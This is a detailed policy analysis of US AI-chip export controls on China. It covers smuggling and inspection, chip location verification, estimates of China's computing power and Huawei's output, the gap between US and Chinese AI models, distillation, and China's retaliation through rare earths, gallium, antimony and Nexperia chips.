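An inspector can confirm that a particular chip is in a given building on a given day. If BIS knows the serial numbers of the chips a data centre bought, the inspector can check a random sample instead of counting every chip. If 10% of the chips are missing, a random check of 30 serial numbers has a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip. If as many are missing as the reports about Megaspeed suggest, checking ten would almost certainly be enough to find one.

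BIS had just one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia in 2023, so a small increase in staff could make a large difference. But chips can be moved after an inspection. One broker described a $120 million order large enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia, yet Epoch AI counts the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly diverted. Inspectors also need the host government's permission, and they can't tell who is using a server remotely by looking at it.

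Customer checks are the only one of these remedies aimed directly at renting. A cloud company can verify who signed the contract, who pays and, with more effort, who owns the customer. It cannot easily tell whether the customer is passing the computing power on. Checks on buyers have the same weakness. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers through a company that had no capacity to use most of them. The company's paperwork would have named a real business outside China, so an inspector would have had to compare its orders with its data centres to see that it was buying more than it could use.

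The November rule adds another difficulty by exempting commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. The same chips can run a recommender one day and train a language model the next. To check whether a customer qualifies for the exemption, a cloud company would need to know what the customer's software does, and customers usually want to keep that private.

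Chips that report their location would help most against smuggling. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key built into its hardware, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,000 kilometres and cannot be in China. A smuggler can only slow the signal, so a distant chip cannot appear close unless someone extracts its cryptographic key. The check cannot locate a chip that does not respond. Such a chip may be in China, switched off, or on a secure network with no outside connection, and an inspector would have to find out which. Even a perfect location check would not reveal who is renting the chip.

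Congress has been considering a requirement of this kind since May 2025, when members introduced the Chip Security Act. Nvidia has developed location software that customers can choose to install, but it opposes building remote controls into its chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them and foreign buyers would stop trusting American products. The concern about trust is justified, because China's regulator questioned Nvidia about the H20 after American lawmakers proposed tracking chips. The security argument is much stronger against a "kill switch" that can disable a chip than against a signed reply that only reveals the chip's distance. Nvidia also objected that there was no evidence of diversion, as Huang claimed in May 2025, but he told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled.

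Voluntary software is of little use against smugglers, because they would not install it. A requirement to install it would have to apply before chips leave the factory or as a condition of software updates, and it would have little effect on chips already in China.

The countries receiving the chips also object. Singapore's government said in February 2025 that products physically delivered there accounted for less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, though its share of Nvidia's sales looked far larger because many companies receive their invoices there. Singapore also says it has no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it charged three men with fraud that month for allegedly deceiving server suppliers about where the equipment would go. Malaysia has required permits for exports of American AI chips since July 2025. Both can point out that the new rule treats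 them as high-risk despite these steps and gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in their markets. Washington needs their police, customs officers and company records to enforce the rule, but it has also threatened to restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

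## Measuring what the controls did to China's AI

The US controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were meant to leave China with less computing power and weaker AI than it would otherwise have had. Judging whether they worked requires knowing how much computing power China has, how many chips it makes, how far its models trail American ones, and what each would have been without the controls. The United States has about seven times China's computing power, and Nvidia's output is about 25 times Huawei's, yet Chinese models are only months behind. Supporters of the controls tend to cite the hardware figures, while critics tend to cite the model gap.

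### China's share of the world's computing power

Pham and Scholten's shares, 74% for the United States and 15% for China, appear to come from Epoch AI's list of large AI computing clusters. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance on that list and China had 15%. According to the website *US vs China*, the list covers only 10% to 20% of the world's clusters by performance, so these are shares of a sample. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch AI's Chinese data as a lower bound because they include only verified systems and China discloses little about its data centres.

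In October 2026 Epoch AI made a newer estimate by tracking chips through customs records and adding the chips China makes itself. It put the US share of all AI computing power since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%. The methods differ too much for the drop from 15% to 10% to be evidence that China's share fell.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up chips from every source and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Chinese-designed chips account for about 900,000, legal imports for 460,000, smuggled chips for 450,000 and rented chips abroad for just over a million. ChinaTalk also estimated the total from the computing power Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and got nearly the same result. A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power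 at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). If that figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* derives a Chinese share of 11% from Epoch AI's data on who owns the world's chips. It measures in gigawatts, which overstates China's share of computing power because Chinese chips do less work per watt. But Epoch AI's ownership data leaves out smuggled chips, which understates China's share.

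| Estimate | US share | China's share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's cluster list, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | Known large clusters |
| Epoch AI's trade data, since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | Imports and domestic production |
| Europe 2031, from ownership data | Not given | 11% | Power use, without smuggled chips |
| ChinaTalk, with rented chips | Not given | 14% | All chips that Chinese companies can use |
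| ChinaTalk, without rented chips | Not given | 9% | Chips inside China, smuggled ones included |

Renting explains much of the difference. The 14% figure better reflects what Chinese developers can use today, while the 9% figure better reflects what they would keep if Washington ended the rentals. The choice of share also affects estimates of how much the 879,000 chips that BIS approved for sale would have increased China's computing power. The increase would have been 40% if China's share were 15%, and almost 60% if it were 10%.

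### Huawei's output and the memory that limits it

Huawei supplies over three-quarters of the computing power in Chinese-designed AI chips, by ChinaTalk's count. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million of its Ascend accelerators in 2026 and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei's output would be 880,000 to Nvidia's 23 million, or just under 4%, with an uncertainty range that reaches 6%. Huawei's best chip of the year, the Ascend 950DT, performs half as many 8-bit operations a second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, though its memory is slightly faster.

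Outsiders have underestimated how many chips Huawei can make. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, deliberately chose a high assumption of 800,000 chips for 2025, double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. But the think tank had calculated that even 800,000 chips would equal only 5% of Nvidia's computing power, so its conclusion that Huawei is far behind Nvidia still holds.

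SMIC makes Huawei's processors without EUV machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia's newest chips use. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to fit about 20% more transistors in the same area by 2028, while TSMC also improves.

SMIC does not publish its yields, but Huawei's designs suggest they are poor. Huawei built its 2025 chip, the 910C, from two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, many of which TSMC had made. For the 950, which depends much more on SMIC, Huawei shrank the pieces to about 400 square millimetres each. If 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, as Epoch AI assumes for illustration, a simple model of random defects gives a yield of 18% for the larger pieces and 35% for the smaller ones.

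High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tightest limit for now. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in late 2024, just before the US restrictions took effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of its share in 2026. Epoch AI estimates this year's production as follows.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT |
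| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM, mostly from CXMT |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

Without foreign memory, Huawei would make about 990,000 chips, equal to 500,000 H100s or 2% of Nvidia's output. Forkast, a trade publication, also doubts that Huawei could make a million. Epoch AI's better-known forecast is that Huawei could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's output through 2028. That forecast counts only chips with Chinese-made HBM, so it leaves out the 950PR, which makes up half of this year's units.

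CXMT is expanding quickly. Epoch AI's model assumes that its HBM production will grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. To find what limits Huawei, the model splits its disadvantage into two factors:

gap in output = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte of HBM

For 2026 this gives 73 × 2.7, or almost 200, and for 2028 it gives 11 × 9, or about 100. The memory shortage eases, but the total gap only halves because Nvidia's chips improve much faster than Huawei's. SMIC's process limits the performance of Huawei's chips, and by 2028 their weaker performance holds Huawei back almost as much as the memory shortage does.

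Huawei's output in 2030 would be at most 18% of what Nvidia will probably make in 2028, even in Epoch AI's optimistic case. That output would still be 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents a year, about as much as the world had installed at the start of 2026. If some dangerous use of AI needs a fixed amount of computing power, China could reach that amount while falling further behind the United States.

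Huawei is also trying to get more out of the chips it can make. It already links 384 of them into one system and plans to link 8,192, though messages between distant chips will have to share crowded connections. It plans to start stacking processors in 2030, which raises density without a better lithography machine. The export controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding the layers. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one such tool, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter.

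### When China might have its own EUV machine

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine early that year. It filled most of a factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

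Other estimates are no earlier. Pham and Scholten cite assessments of 2030 at the soonest, and Epoch AI expects a Chinese machine only after 2030. Producing the light is an early step, since a factory also needs nearly perfect mirrors and a machine that runs day and night. ASML took almost two decades to get from its first prototype to commercial chips. China should need less time because it can hire people who have done the work and take apart the older machines it owns. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei has bought more than $9 billion of chipmaking tools, both to equip its own factories and to copy the tools through its toolmaker SiCarrier.

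### The gap between models

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, its Capabilities Index. It measures China's lag by how long ago an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that the measured gap depends on how the analyst matches the models. In July 2025 Alibaba released a Qwen3 model that scored 145.3. Among the American models that had set a new top score, the nearest below it was a March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 144.0, and the nearest above was OpenAI's o3 from April, at 146.8. Matching Qwen3 to Gemini gives a gap of four months, and matching it to o3 gives just over three. The uncertainty in the scores matters more than the choice of match,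 because Qwen3's range of 141.9 to 148.4 includes the scores of both American models. Scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines through each country's models and measure the distance between the lines.

Estimates of China's AI lag in 2026 range from about four to eight months. In April, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing office, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier on a set of tests. Epoch AI finds that since January the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this is a fair guide to the national gap.

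Some estimates of the American lead shrank further after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) says the model "all but erased" that lead, after it beat the top American models in a coding comparison by the evaluator Arena. 观察者网's *“中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Bloomberg, quotes Arena's co-founder Ion Stoica as putting the gap at two to three months. The same week, an unnamed Anthropic executive put it at six to twelve months, though neither the executive nor Stoica is a disinterested source.

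Government tests of hacking ability gave a very different result. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly less capable at hacking than the most recent American models. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that it scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. This matters more than the coding result to anyone worried about a decisive lead, because hacking could disable other states' defences.

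A gap in percentage points can mislead too. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports a 2.7% gap between the top American and Chinese models. That figure comes from Arena's leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes. Two models can win similar numbers of votes on everyday questions but differ greatly on hard ones. All these comparisons also omit unreleased models.

### Why the models are closer than the chips

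A country with a seventh of the leader's computing power would be about 13 months behind if software efficiency improved sixfold a year. Some researchers find a 16-fold yearly improvement for models that are catching up, which would put the country about eight and a half months behind. Fast imitation could therefore explain most of the observed gap, but Chinese developers also have other advantages.

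DeepSeek made Chinese AI developers famous for training models efficiently. On 20 January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American models then on sale. Anyone could download it. A week later Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion in a day. Investors had noticed that DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, at only $5.6 million. That figure excluded the cost of earlier experiments, staff and buying the chips.

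DeepSeek built R1 using H800s, which the controls allowed until October 2023, so R1 does not prove that the controls failed, though many people took it that way. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s. DeepSeek's attempt to train a successor, R2, on Huawei's chips is better evidence about Chinese hardware. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for several more years.

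DeepSeek did train V3 efficiently. Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations and that training xAI's Grok 3, released two months later, took roughly 100 times as many. Grok 3 scored 138.7 on the Capabilities Index, and the March 2025 version of V3 scored 136.5. Grok 3 is an extreme case, since xAI used far more computing power than its rivals, but it shows how little an advantage in chips can help a company that uses them less well.

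Another explanation, from the forecasting group the AI Futures Project, is that no company controls a whole country's chips. The group estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5% to 10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. These figures explain less of today's gap than the group suggests, because OpenAI's computing advantage over DeepSeek is about as large as America's over China. But they do show that Beijing could give one developer far more computing power by pooling the chips China already has.

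Overseas rental makes up more than a third of ChinaTalk's total. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use these rented chips for large training runs, because signals are delayed between China and the data centres. The delay matters little if the whole run takes place in one foreign data centre. Chinese limits on sending data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the answers and any reasoning it shows, and trains its own model to produce similar text. This avoids much of the trial and error of teaching a model to reason from scratch. In its R1 paper, DeepSeek trained one copy of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights by trial and error and another on R1's outputs. The first solved 47% of the problems from a mathematics competition, and the second solved 72.6%.

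Chinese companies can also distill American models through ordinary accounts, which chip controls do not prevent. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The number of exchanges does not measure how much the Chinese models improved as a result. Because distillation needs a stronger model to copy, it helps a follower stay close but does little to help it overtake the leader.

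The chip shortage may affect how widely Chinese companies can offer their models more than how good the models are. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. Lower prices and free downloads account for some of that difference.

### Effects on companies

The best-known study of the cost to American firms is *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2024), by Crosignani, Han and colleagues. It compares US companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls with other US companies, before and after the controls. Around the announcements, the affected suppliers' share prices fell about 2.5% more than market movements would predict, a combined loss of about $130 billion. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell too. The suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese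 customers, even ones the controls did not cover, and the economists found no sign that they replaced those customers with partners at home or in friendly countries.

The study covers the years before the AI boom, and the fall in share prices reflects only what investors expected to lose. Nvidia has since found other buyers for nearly everything it can make. The result is therefore a better guide to what controls cost ordinary suppliers than to what they cost the leading chip designers in 2026.

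In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) measured how software developers reacted to US policy announcements by counting how often they made their own copies of public language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Around the announcements, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that save computing power after the 2022 controls. Both changes fit the idea that scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient, but major model releases in the same weeks could also have caused the increase in copying.

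### What China would have had without the controls

Nvidia's sales of the H20 give a rough estimate of how much computing power the controls kept out of China. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, equal in computing power to 224,000 H100s. If Nvidia had sold them the same number of H100s instead, China would have about 1.3 million H100 equivalents more computing power, an increase of 70%. This is an upper limit, because H100s cost more and were scarce. The restriction did little to stop China from running models, since the H20 has faster memory than the H100.

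IFP, the Washington think tank that also forecast China's overseas rental, made a similar comparison for 2026. It estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new computing power as China if there were no chip exports or smuggling. If Washington approved exports of the B30A, a scaled-down version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, the ratio would fall below four. This second estimate assumes that Beijing would let companies buy the chips, which its treatment of the H200 makes doubtful.

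Nobody has a comparable estimate for models. Epoch AI's series on the gap starts in 2023, after the first broad controls, so it has no data from before them for comparison.

### Whether the controls sped up Chinese self-sufficiency

Pham and Scholten argue that broad and inconsistent controls speed up China's efforts to do without foreign chips. The timing of some events supports their argument. Epoch AI found that Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of computing power in China, at least on paper, after tighter US rules interrupted sales of the H20. Huawei also recovered from the 2019 ban and, as *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes, developed its own phone operating system because it had to.

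Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry before the controls. It set up a large state fund for chips in 2014, and Jin and colleagues note that its Five-Year Plan for 2016 to 2020 made technological self-reliance a national priority. But this doesn't show that Chinese companies would have bought domestic chips without the controls. Internet companies preferred Nvidia, and subsidies could not give Huawei the large customers it needed to find the faults in its chips and software. The controls gave it those customers. They therefore probably increased China's effort while reducing what it could achieve, because they also denied Chinese factories EUV machines and the best tools for making HBM.

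Some of the disagreement comes from how people measure self-sufficiency. China's reliance on foreign AI chips fell from 90% in 2021 to under 60% in 2025, but lower imports alone could have caused a fall of that kind. If domestic output had stayed the same, a five-sixths drop in imports would have lowered the figure to 60%. Chinese output did grow, but the percentage by itself cannot show by how much, or whether the controls were the reason. China also remains heavily exposed to disruptions in the chip supply chain. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that it was 2.7 times as vulnerable to them as the United States.

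Comparing products that came under control at different times would be a better test. In December 2024 Washington restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but not ordinary memory, and the Chinese company CXMT makes both with state support. If CXMT's spending on HBM then rose more than its spending on ordinary memory, and that difference was larger than at SK hynix and Samsung, the controls would be the likely cause, unless CXMT had already ordered the HBM equipment in 2023.

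Purchase records from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance would help separate demand from government support. They would show how much each company bought from Huawei while it could still buy Nvidia's H20, how much it bought after the ban, and whether it cut its Huawei orders once Nvidia's chips became available again. The H200 approvals of 2026 could have shown whether the companies would cut those orders, but Beijing held up the imports, so they never had a free choice. Comparing SMIC's yields and capacity in each year with its plans from before 2019 would show whether its factories are ahead of where Beijing had intended them to be.

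## Preparing for retaliation with minerals, magnets and older chips

China has often answered US chip controls by restricting materials that foreign manufacturers buy from it. In October 2023 it announced export licensing for graphite three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. In December 2024 it all but banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, one day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Anyone planning a new control therefore needs to know what China could withhold in return, how soon the loss would hurt and how long it would take to find other suppliers or substitutes.

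### What the materials do

These materials matter less in AI accelerators than in the machines that make chips, the equipment that powers data centres, and weapons.

| Material | Chips and chipmaking | Power equipment | Weapons | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Radio chips, lasers for optical links | Fast-switching power converters | Radar, jammers | 99% of primary production |
| Germanium | Layers in some transistors, optical fibre | Little | Thermal-imaging lenses, satellite solar cells | About 60% of refining |
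| Antimony | Additive in silicon, flame retardant in plastics | Lead-acid backup batteries | Ammunition primers, infrared detectors | About half of mining |
| Graphite | Hot parts of furnaces that grow silicon crystals | Lithium-ion batteries | Rocket nozzles | About 80% of natural graphite, over 90% of battery-grade material |
| Dysprosium, terbium | Magnets in precision motors | Magnets in motors and wind turbines | Magnets that steer missiles | Nearly all refining |
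| Yttrium | Linings of etching machines | Coatings on gas-turbine blades | Jet engines, lasers | Nearly all refining |

The figures for gallium and natural graphite come from The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). The others are less precise estimates that change from year to year.

Dysprosium, terbium and yttrium are heavy rare earths, the scarcer half of the rare earth group. The strongest permanent magnets consist mainly of neodymium, iron and boron, and they lose strength as they heat up. Replacing a few per cent of the neodymium with dysprosium or terbium lets a magnet work in a hot motor. Yttrium oxide protects the walls of etching machines from plasma, which would erode them and cause particles to fall onto the wafers.

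China has also restricted "superhard materials", chiefly synthetic diamond. The law firm Pillsbury lists diamond powders, grinding wheels and wire saws among the controlled items. Wafer makers use these saws to slice silicon crystals.

### Why refining is the chokepoint

Many countries have rare earth ore, but China does most of the processing. According to the International Energy Agency, China mines about 60% of the world's supply of the rare earths used in magnets, refines 91%, and makes 94% of the strongest type of magnet. Until April 2025, the only large American rare earth mine, at Mountain Pass in California, sent much of its output to China for processing.

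Refining is difficult because rare earths are chemically almost identical. A refinery dissolves the ore in acid and mixes the solution with an oily liquid that takes up one metal slightly more readily than its neighbour. The liquids separate, and the refinery repeats the step in the next tank. Suppose each stage raises the ratio of one metal to its neighbour by a factor of 1.5. To get 99.9% purity at both ends of the line, a refinery needs at least

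2 × ln(999) / ln(1.5) ≈ 34 stages

A real plant needs more, and it has to repeat the process for other pairs of metals. Chinese engineers have had decades to learn which settings work for which ore.

Gallium and germanium are by-products. Alumina refineries can extract gallium from the liquid in which they dissolve bauxite, and most germanium comes from zinc smelting or coal ash. Alumina refineries earn so little from gallium that they don't process more bauxite when the gallium price rises. To supply more gallium, a refinery has to install extraction equipment, and few outside China have done so because cheap Chinese gallium made the investment unprofitable. Germany's producer stopped making gallium in 2016.

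Two Chinese rules would protect this position, though China has suspended both for now. Notice 56 of October 2025 covers extraction tanks with mixing chambers of 0.5 to 14.2 cubic metres and roasting kilns up to 80 metres long. According to Pillsbury, it also covers the chemicals used in separation, while Notice 62 covers refining know-how, including what Chinese experts pass on through teaching, consulting or working for a foreign company. If the notices took effect, a country could still open a mine, but it would find it harder to build the refinery.

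### From the halt to Japan to the US ban

In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with Japanese coast guard vessels near disputed islands. Shipments of rare earths from China to Japan then stopped or slowed for about two months. Beijing denied ordering an embargo, and scholars still disagree about how complete the halt was. Japan released the captain within three weeks, but China had also detained four Japanese citizens, so the loss of rare earths may not have been the main reason for his release.

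Some rare earth prices rose more than tenfold by mid-2011, partly because China cut export quotas for all buyers. Japan responded by using less, recycling more and financing Lynas, an Australian company that mines in Australia and refines in Malaysia. Prices then collapsed, and Molycorp, which had reopened the Mountain Pass mine during the boom, went bankrupt in 2015. The episode showed that an export halt could produce rival suppliers, but that they could fail once Chinese supply returned.

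China began formal licensing in August 2023, when it required permits to export gallium and germanium. Customs recorded no exports of either that month, but shipments later resumed. Licensing lets Beijing refuse exports and also collect information, because applicants have to disclose who will use the material and for what. Farrell and Newman described a similar advantage in payment networks, which they called the "panopticon effect".

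China's Notice 46 of December 2024 targeted only the United States. It banned exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to American military users. It also barred, "in principle", licenses to export gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and required stricter checks on graphite exports. Anyone in any country who passed the Chinese goods on to Americans would be liable. China had adopted the American practice of claiming authority over goods after they leave its territory, but it had little ability to track them.

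### The controls of April and October 2025

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven medium and heavy rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The rule, Notice 18, covers metals, alloys, compounds, magnets and sputtering targets, which are pieces of metal that chipmakers bombard with ions to coat a wafer. It applies to every destination, so an American company can't avoid it by buying through Germany. Pillsbury notes a large exemption for electronic components and products made from the magnets. A manufacturer can avoid the control by having a Chinese factory build the motor as well as the magnet, which moves more work to China.

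The October rules went much further. They followed the US Affiliates Rule by ten days, and the most ambitious was MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), from China's commerce ministry. It requires a Chinese licence for trade between two foreign countries in three situations:

- the item comes from China and is on the notice's list;
- a foreign factory made the item with Chinese rare earth technology and Chinese rare earths;
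- a foreign factory made the item, and listed Chinese rare earths account for at least 0.1% of its value.

The listed goods are magnets, sputtering targets, and parts that contain the magnets. A €5,000 motor would meet the 0.1% threshold if its dysprosium and other listed rare earths were worth €5. A €170 million EUV lithography machine would need €170,000 worth of them, so its motors could require a licence as spare parts even if the whole machine did not. Finished chips are not on the list, although news reports often said the rule covered any chip with a trace of rare earths. But the declaration that sellers must give buyers applies the 0.1% test to any item that "can be used independently", which leaves the status of complete machines unclear.

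By comparison, the usual US threshold is 25%. The Chinese rule treats Taiwan as outside the border for this purpose, so it would apply to TSMC's suppliers.

MOFCOM would in principle refuse sales to foreign military users, and to companies on its control lists and subsidiaries in which they hold at least 50%. It would review applications one by one if the goods were for

- logic chips of 14 nm or below;
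- memory chips with 256 or more layers;
- the equipment, testing tools or materials used to make either;
- research on AI with potential military uses.

The 14 nm threshold resembles the one in the US rules of October 2022. The 256-layer threshold concerns flash storage, which has hundreds of layers inside each chip. It would not cover HBM, which stacks at most a few dozen separate chips, but the AI clause might. Case-by-case review lets Beijing approve materials for one foundry and delay them for another without publishing a reason.

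Nobody has seen how strictly China would enforce the 0.1% test, which was due to start on 1 December 2025. Chen and Woo (2025) reported on 7 November that Beijing had suspended the October measures with immediate effect. Enforcement would have depended on foreign companies' own declarations, but if China had caught a company breaking the rule, it could have cut off that company's supply of rare earths, much as Washington put pressure on foundries that needed American tools.

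### Prices, halted factories and rerouting

China's exports of rare earth magnets fell to about 1,200 tonnes in May 2025, 74% less than a year earlier. Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week that month for lack of magnets, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift in Japan. By June, China had approved only about a quarter of European parts makers' licence applications, and several of these companies had shut production lines. Exports recovered over the summer as China issued more licences. The best-documented stoppages were in the car industry, which keeps small stocks and uses many motors.

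Price gaps between China and other markets show how scarce the materials became abroad. By November 2025, yttrium oxide cost about $270 a kilogram in Europe, roughly 45 times as much as in January, compared with about $7 in China. The price of dysprosium in Europe tripled within weeks of the April rule. Antimony rose from about $12,000 a tonne at the start of 2024 to almost $40,000 by the end of the year. These markets are small and have few trades, so the prices reflect the last buyers' panic more than the cost to buyers as a whole.

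Traders undermined China's ban on antimony exports to the United States within months. Between December 2024 and April 2025, the United States imported more than 3,800 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, almost as much as in the previous three years together. Both countries had become leading buyers of Chinese antimony for the first time. American buyers could still get antimony, but they paid more for it. The April licensing rules were harder to evade because they covered all destinations and because a magnet has to meet its buyer's specification, whereas antimony oxide is a bulk powder.

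In a study published shortly before the ban, the US Geological Survey estimated that a complete loss of Chinese gallium and germanium would reduce US GDP by $3.4 billion, or only about 0.01%. Most of that loss would come from gallium. But this figure measures lost output, and a radar that the armed forces can't replace may be worth more to them than its price. The estimate also leaves out rare earths, and a lack of them stops production of much more expensive goods.

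### Nexperia and older chips

Retaliation can also involve finished chips. Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple diodes and transistors that often cost a few cents. Cars contain hundreds of them, and servers use similar parts to regulate power. Nexperia's main wafer factories are in Germany and Britain, but it packages about 70% of its chips in Dongguan, in southern China.

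The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. The Affiliates Rule of 29 September 2025 would have extended the restrictions to Nexperia, and American officials had told the Dutch that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to get an exemption. On 30 September the Dutch government took power over Nexperia's major decisions under a 1952 law, citing fears that the company's Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. A court suspended him a week later.

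China responded on 4 October by blocking exports from the Dongguan plant. Honda halted a factory in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada, and later put the cost of the shortage at ¥150 billion, about $1 billion. Nexperia's Dutch management stopped sending wafers to Dongguan because the Chinese unit no longer accepted its authority, so each half of the company then had something the other needed. China began allowing exports for civilian use in November, after the two presidents' truce. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, but the fight over control of the company continued.

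A market-share test would have missed this risk, because Infineon, Onsemi and others sell equivalents of most Nexperia parts. But carmakers have to test a new part before using it, which takes months, and many had only weeks of stock. The dispute also showed that control of the company mattered less than control of the plant where the last production step took place, since the Dutch state could overrule the chief executive but couldn't make a plant in Dongguan ship chips.

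AI's comparable weakness is in server boards and power supplies. Server makers can afford to outbid carmakers for a five-cent transistor, so a similar embargo would probably delay deliveries by weeks while they approved other parts. China's growing share of the older-chip market worsens the problem each year. The US government found in December 2025 that China's practices in this market were unfair, but it set the new tariff at zero until June 2027, a rate more consistent with the trade truce than with that finding.

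### What China got in return

In mid-2025, the United States and China withheld supplies from each other and then bargained to restore them. After a first truce in May, American officials accused China of delaying magnet licences. Washington then stopped sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted that restriction in early July, after talks in London, and agreed later that month to license Nvidia's H20 chip. Farrell and Newman write that US officials acknowledged making concessions on chips in return for minerals. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said publicly that the H20 decision was part of the deal on magnets.

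This comes close to proving deterrence, but the administration had other reasons to sell the H20. Nvidia had lobbied for the sales, and some officials believed the sales would slow Huawei's growth. Lutnick may also have wanted to present a commercial decision as part of a negotiated deal.

The autumn exchange is clearer. According to MNI's *US-CHINA*, suspending the Affiliates Rule was a key Chinese aim when Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October 2025. Within days of the meeting, each side suspended its newest export controls for about a year. Washington gave up a rule it wanted for its own sake in order to remove a Chinese rule that had been in place for three weeks. China's threat therefore weakened enforcement against Chinese companies, even though the 0.1% test never took effect.

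### Which controls are paused, and until when

*US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a two-month extension of the truce on 23 September 2026, while the governments explored a wider agreement. News reports have since given both 10 and 27 January 2027 as the end of China's mineral pause, and both dates are correct because they are for different controls.

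| Measure | Status | Pause ends |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 controls on rare earths, batteries and synthetic diamond (Notices 55–58, 61 and 62) | Suspended | 10 January 2027 |
| Near-ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States, with stricter graphite checks (Notice 46, clause 2) | Suspended | 27 January 2027 |
| US Affiliates Rule | Suspended | 10 January 2027 |
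| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users (Notice 46, clause 1) | In force | – |
| Licensing of seven rare earths and their magnets (Notice 18) | In force | – |
| Licensing of tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium items (Notice 10) | In force | – |

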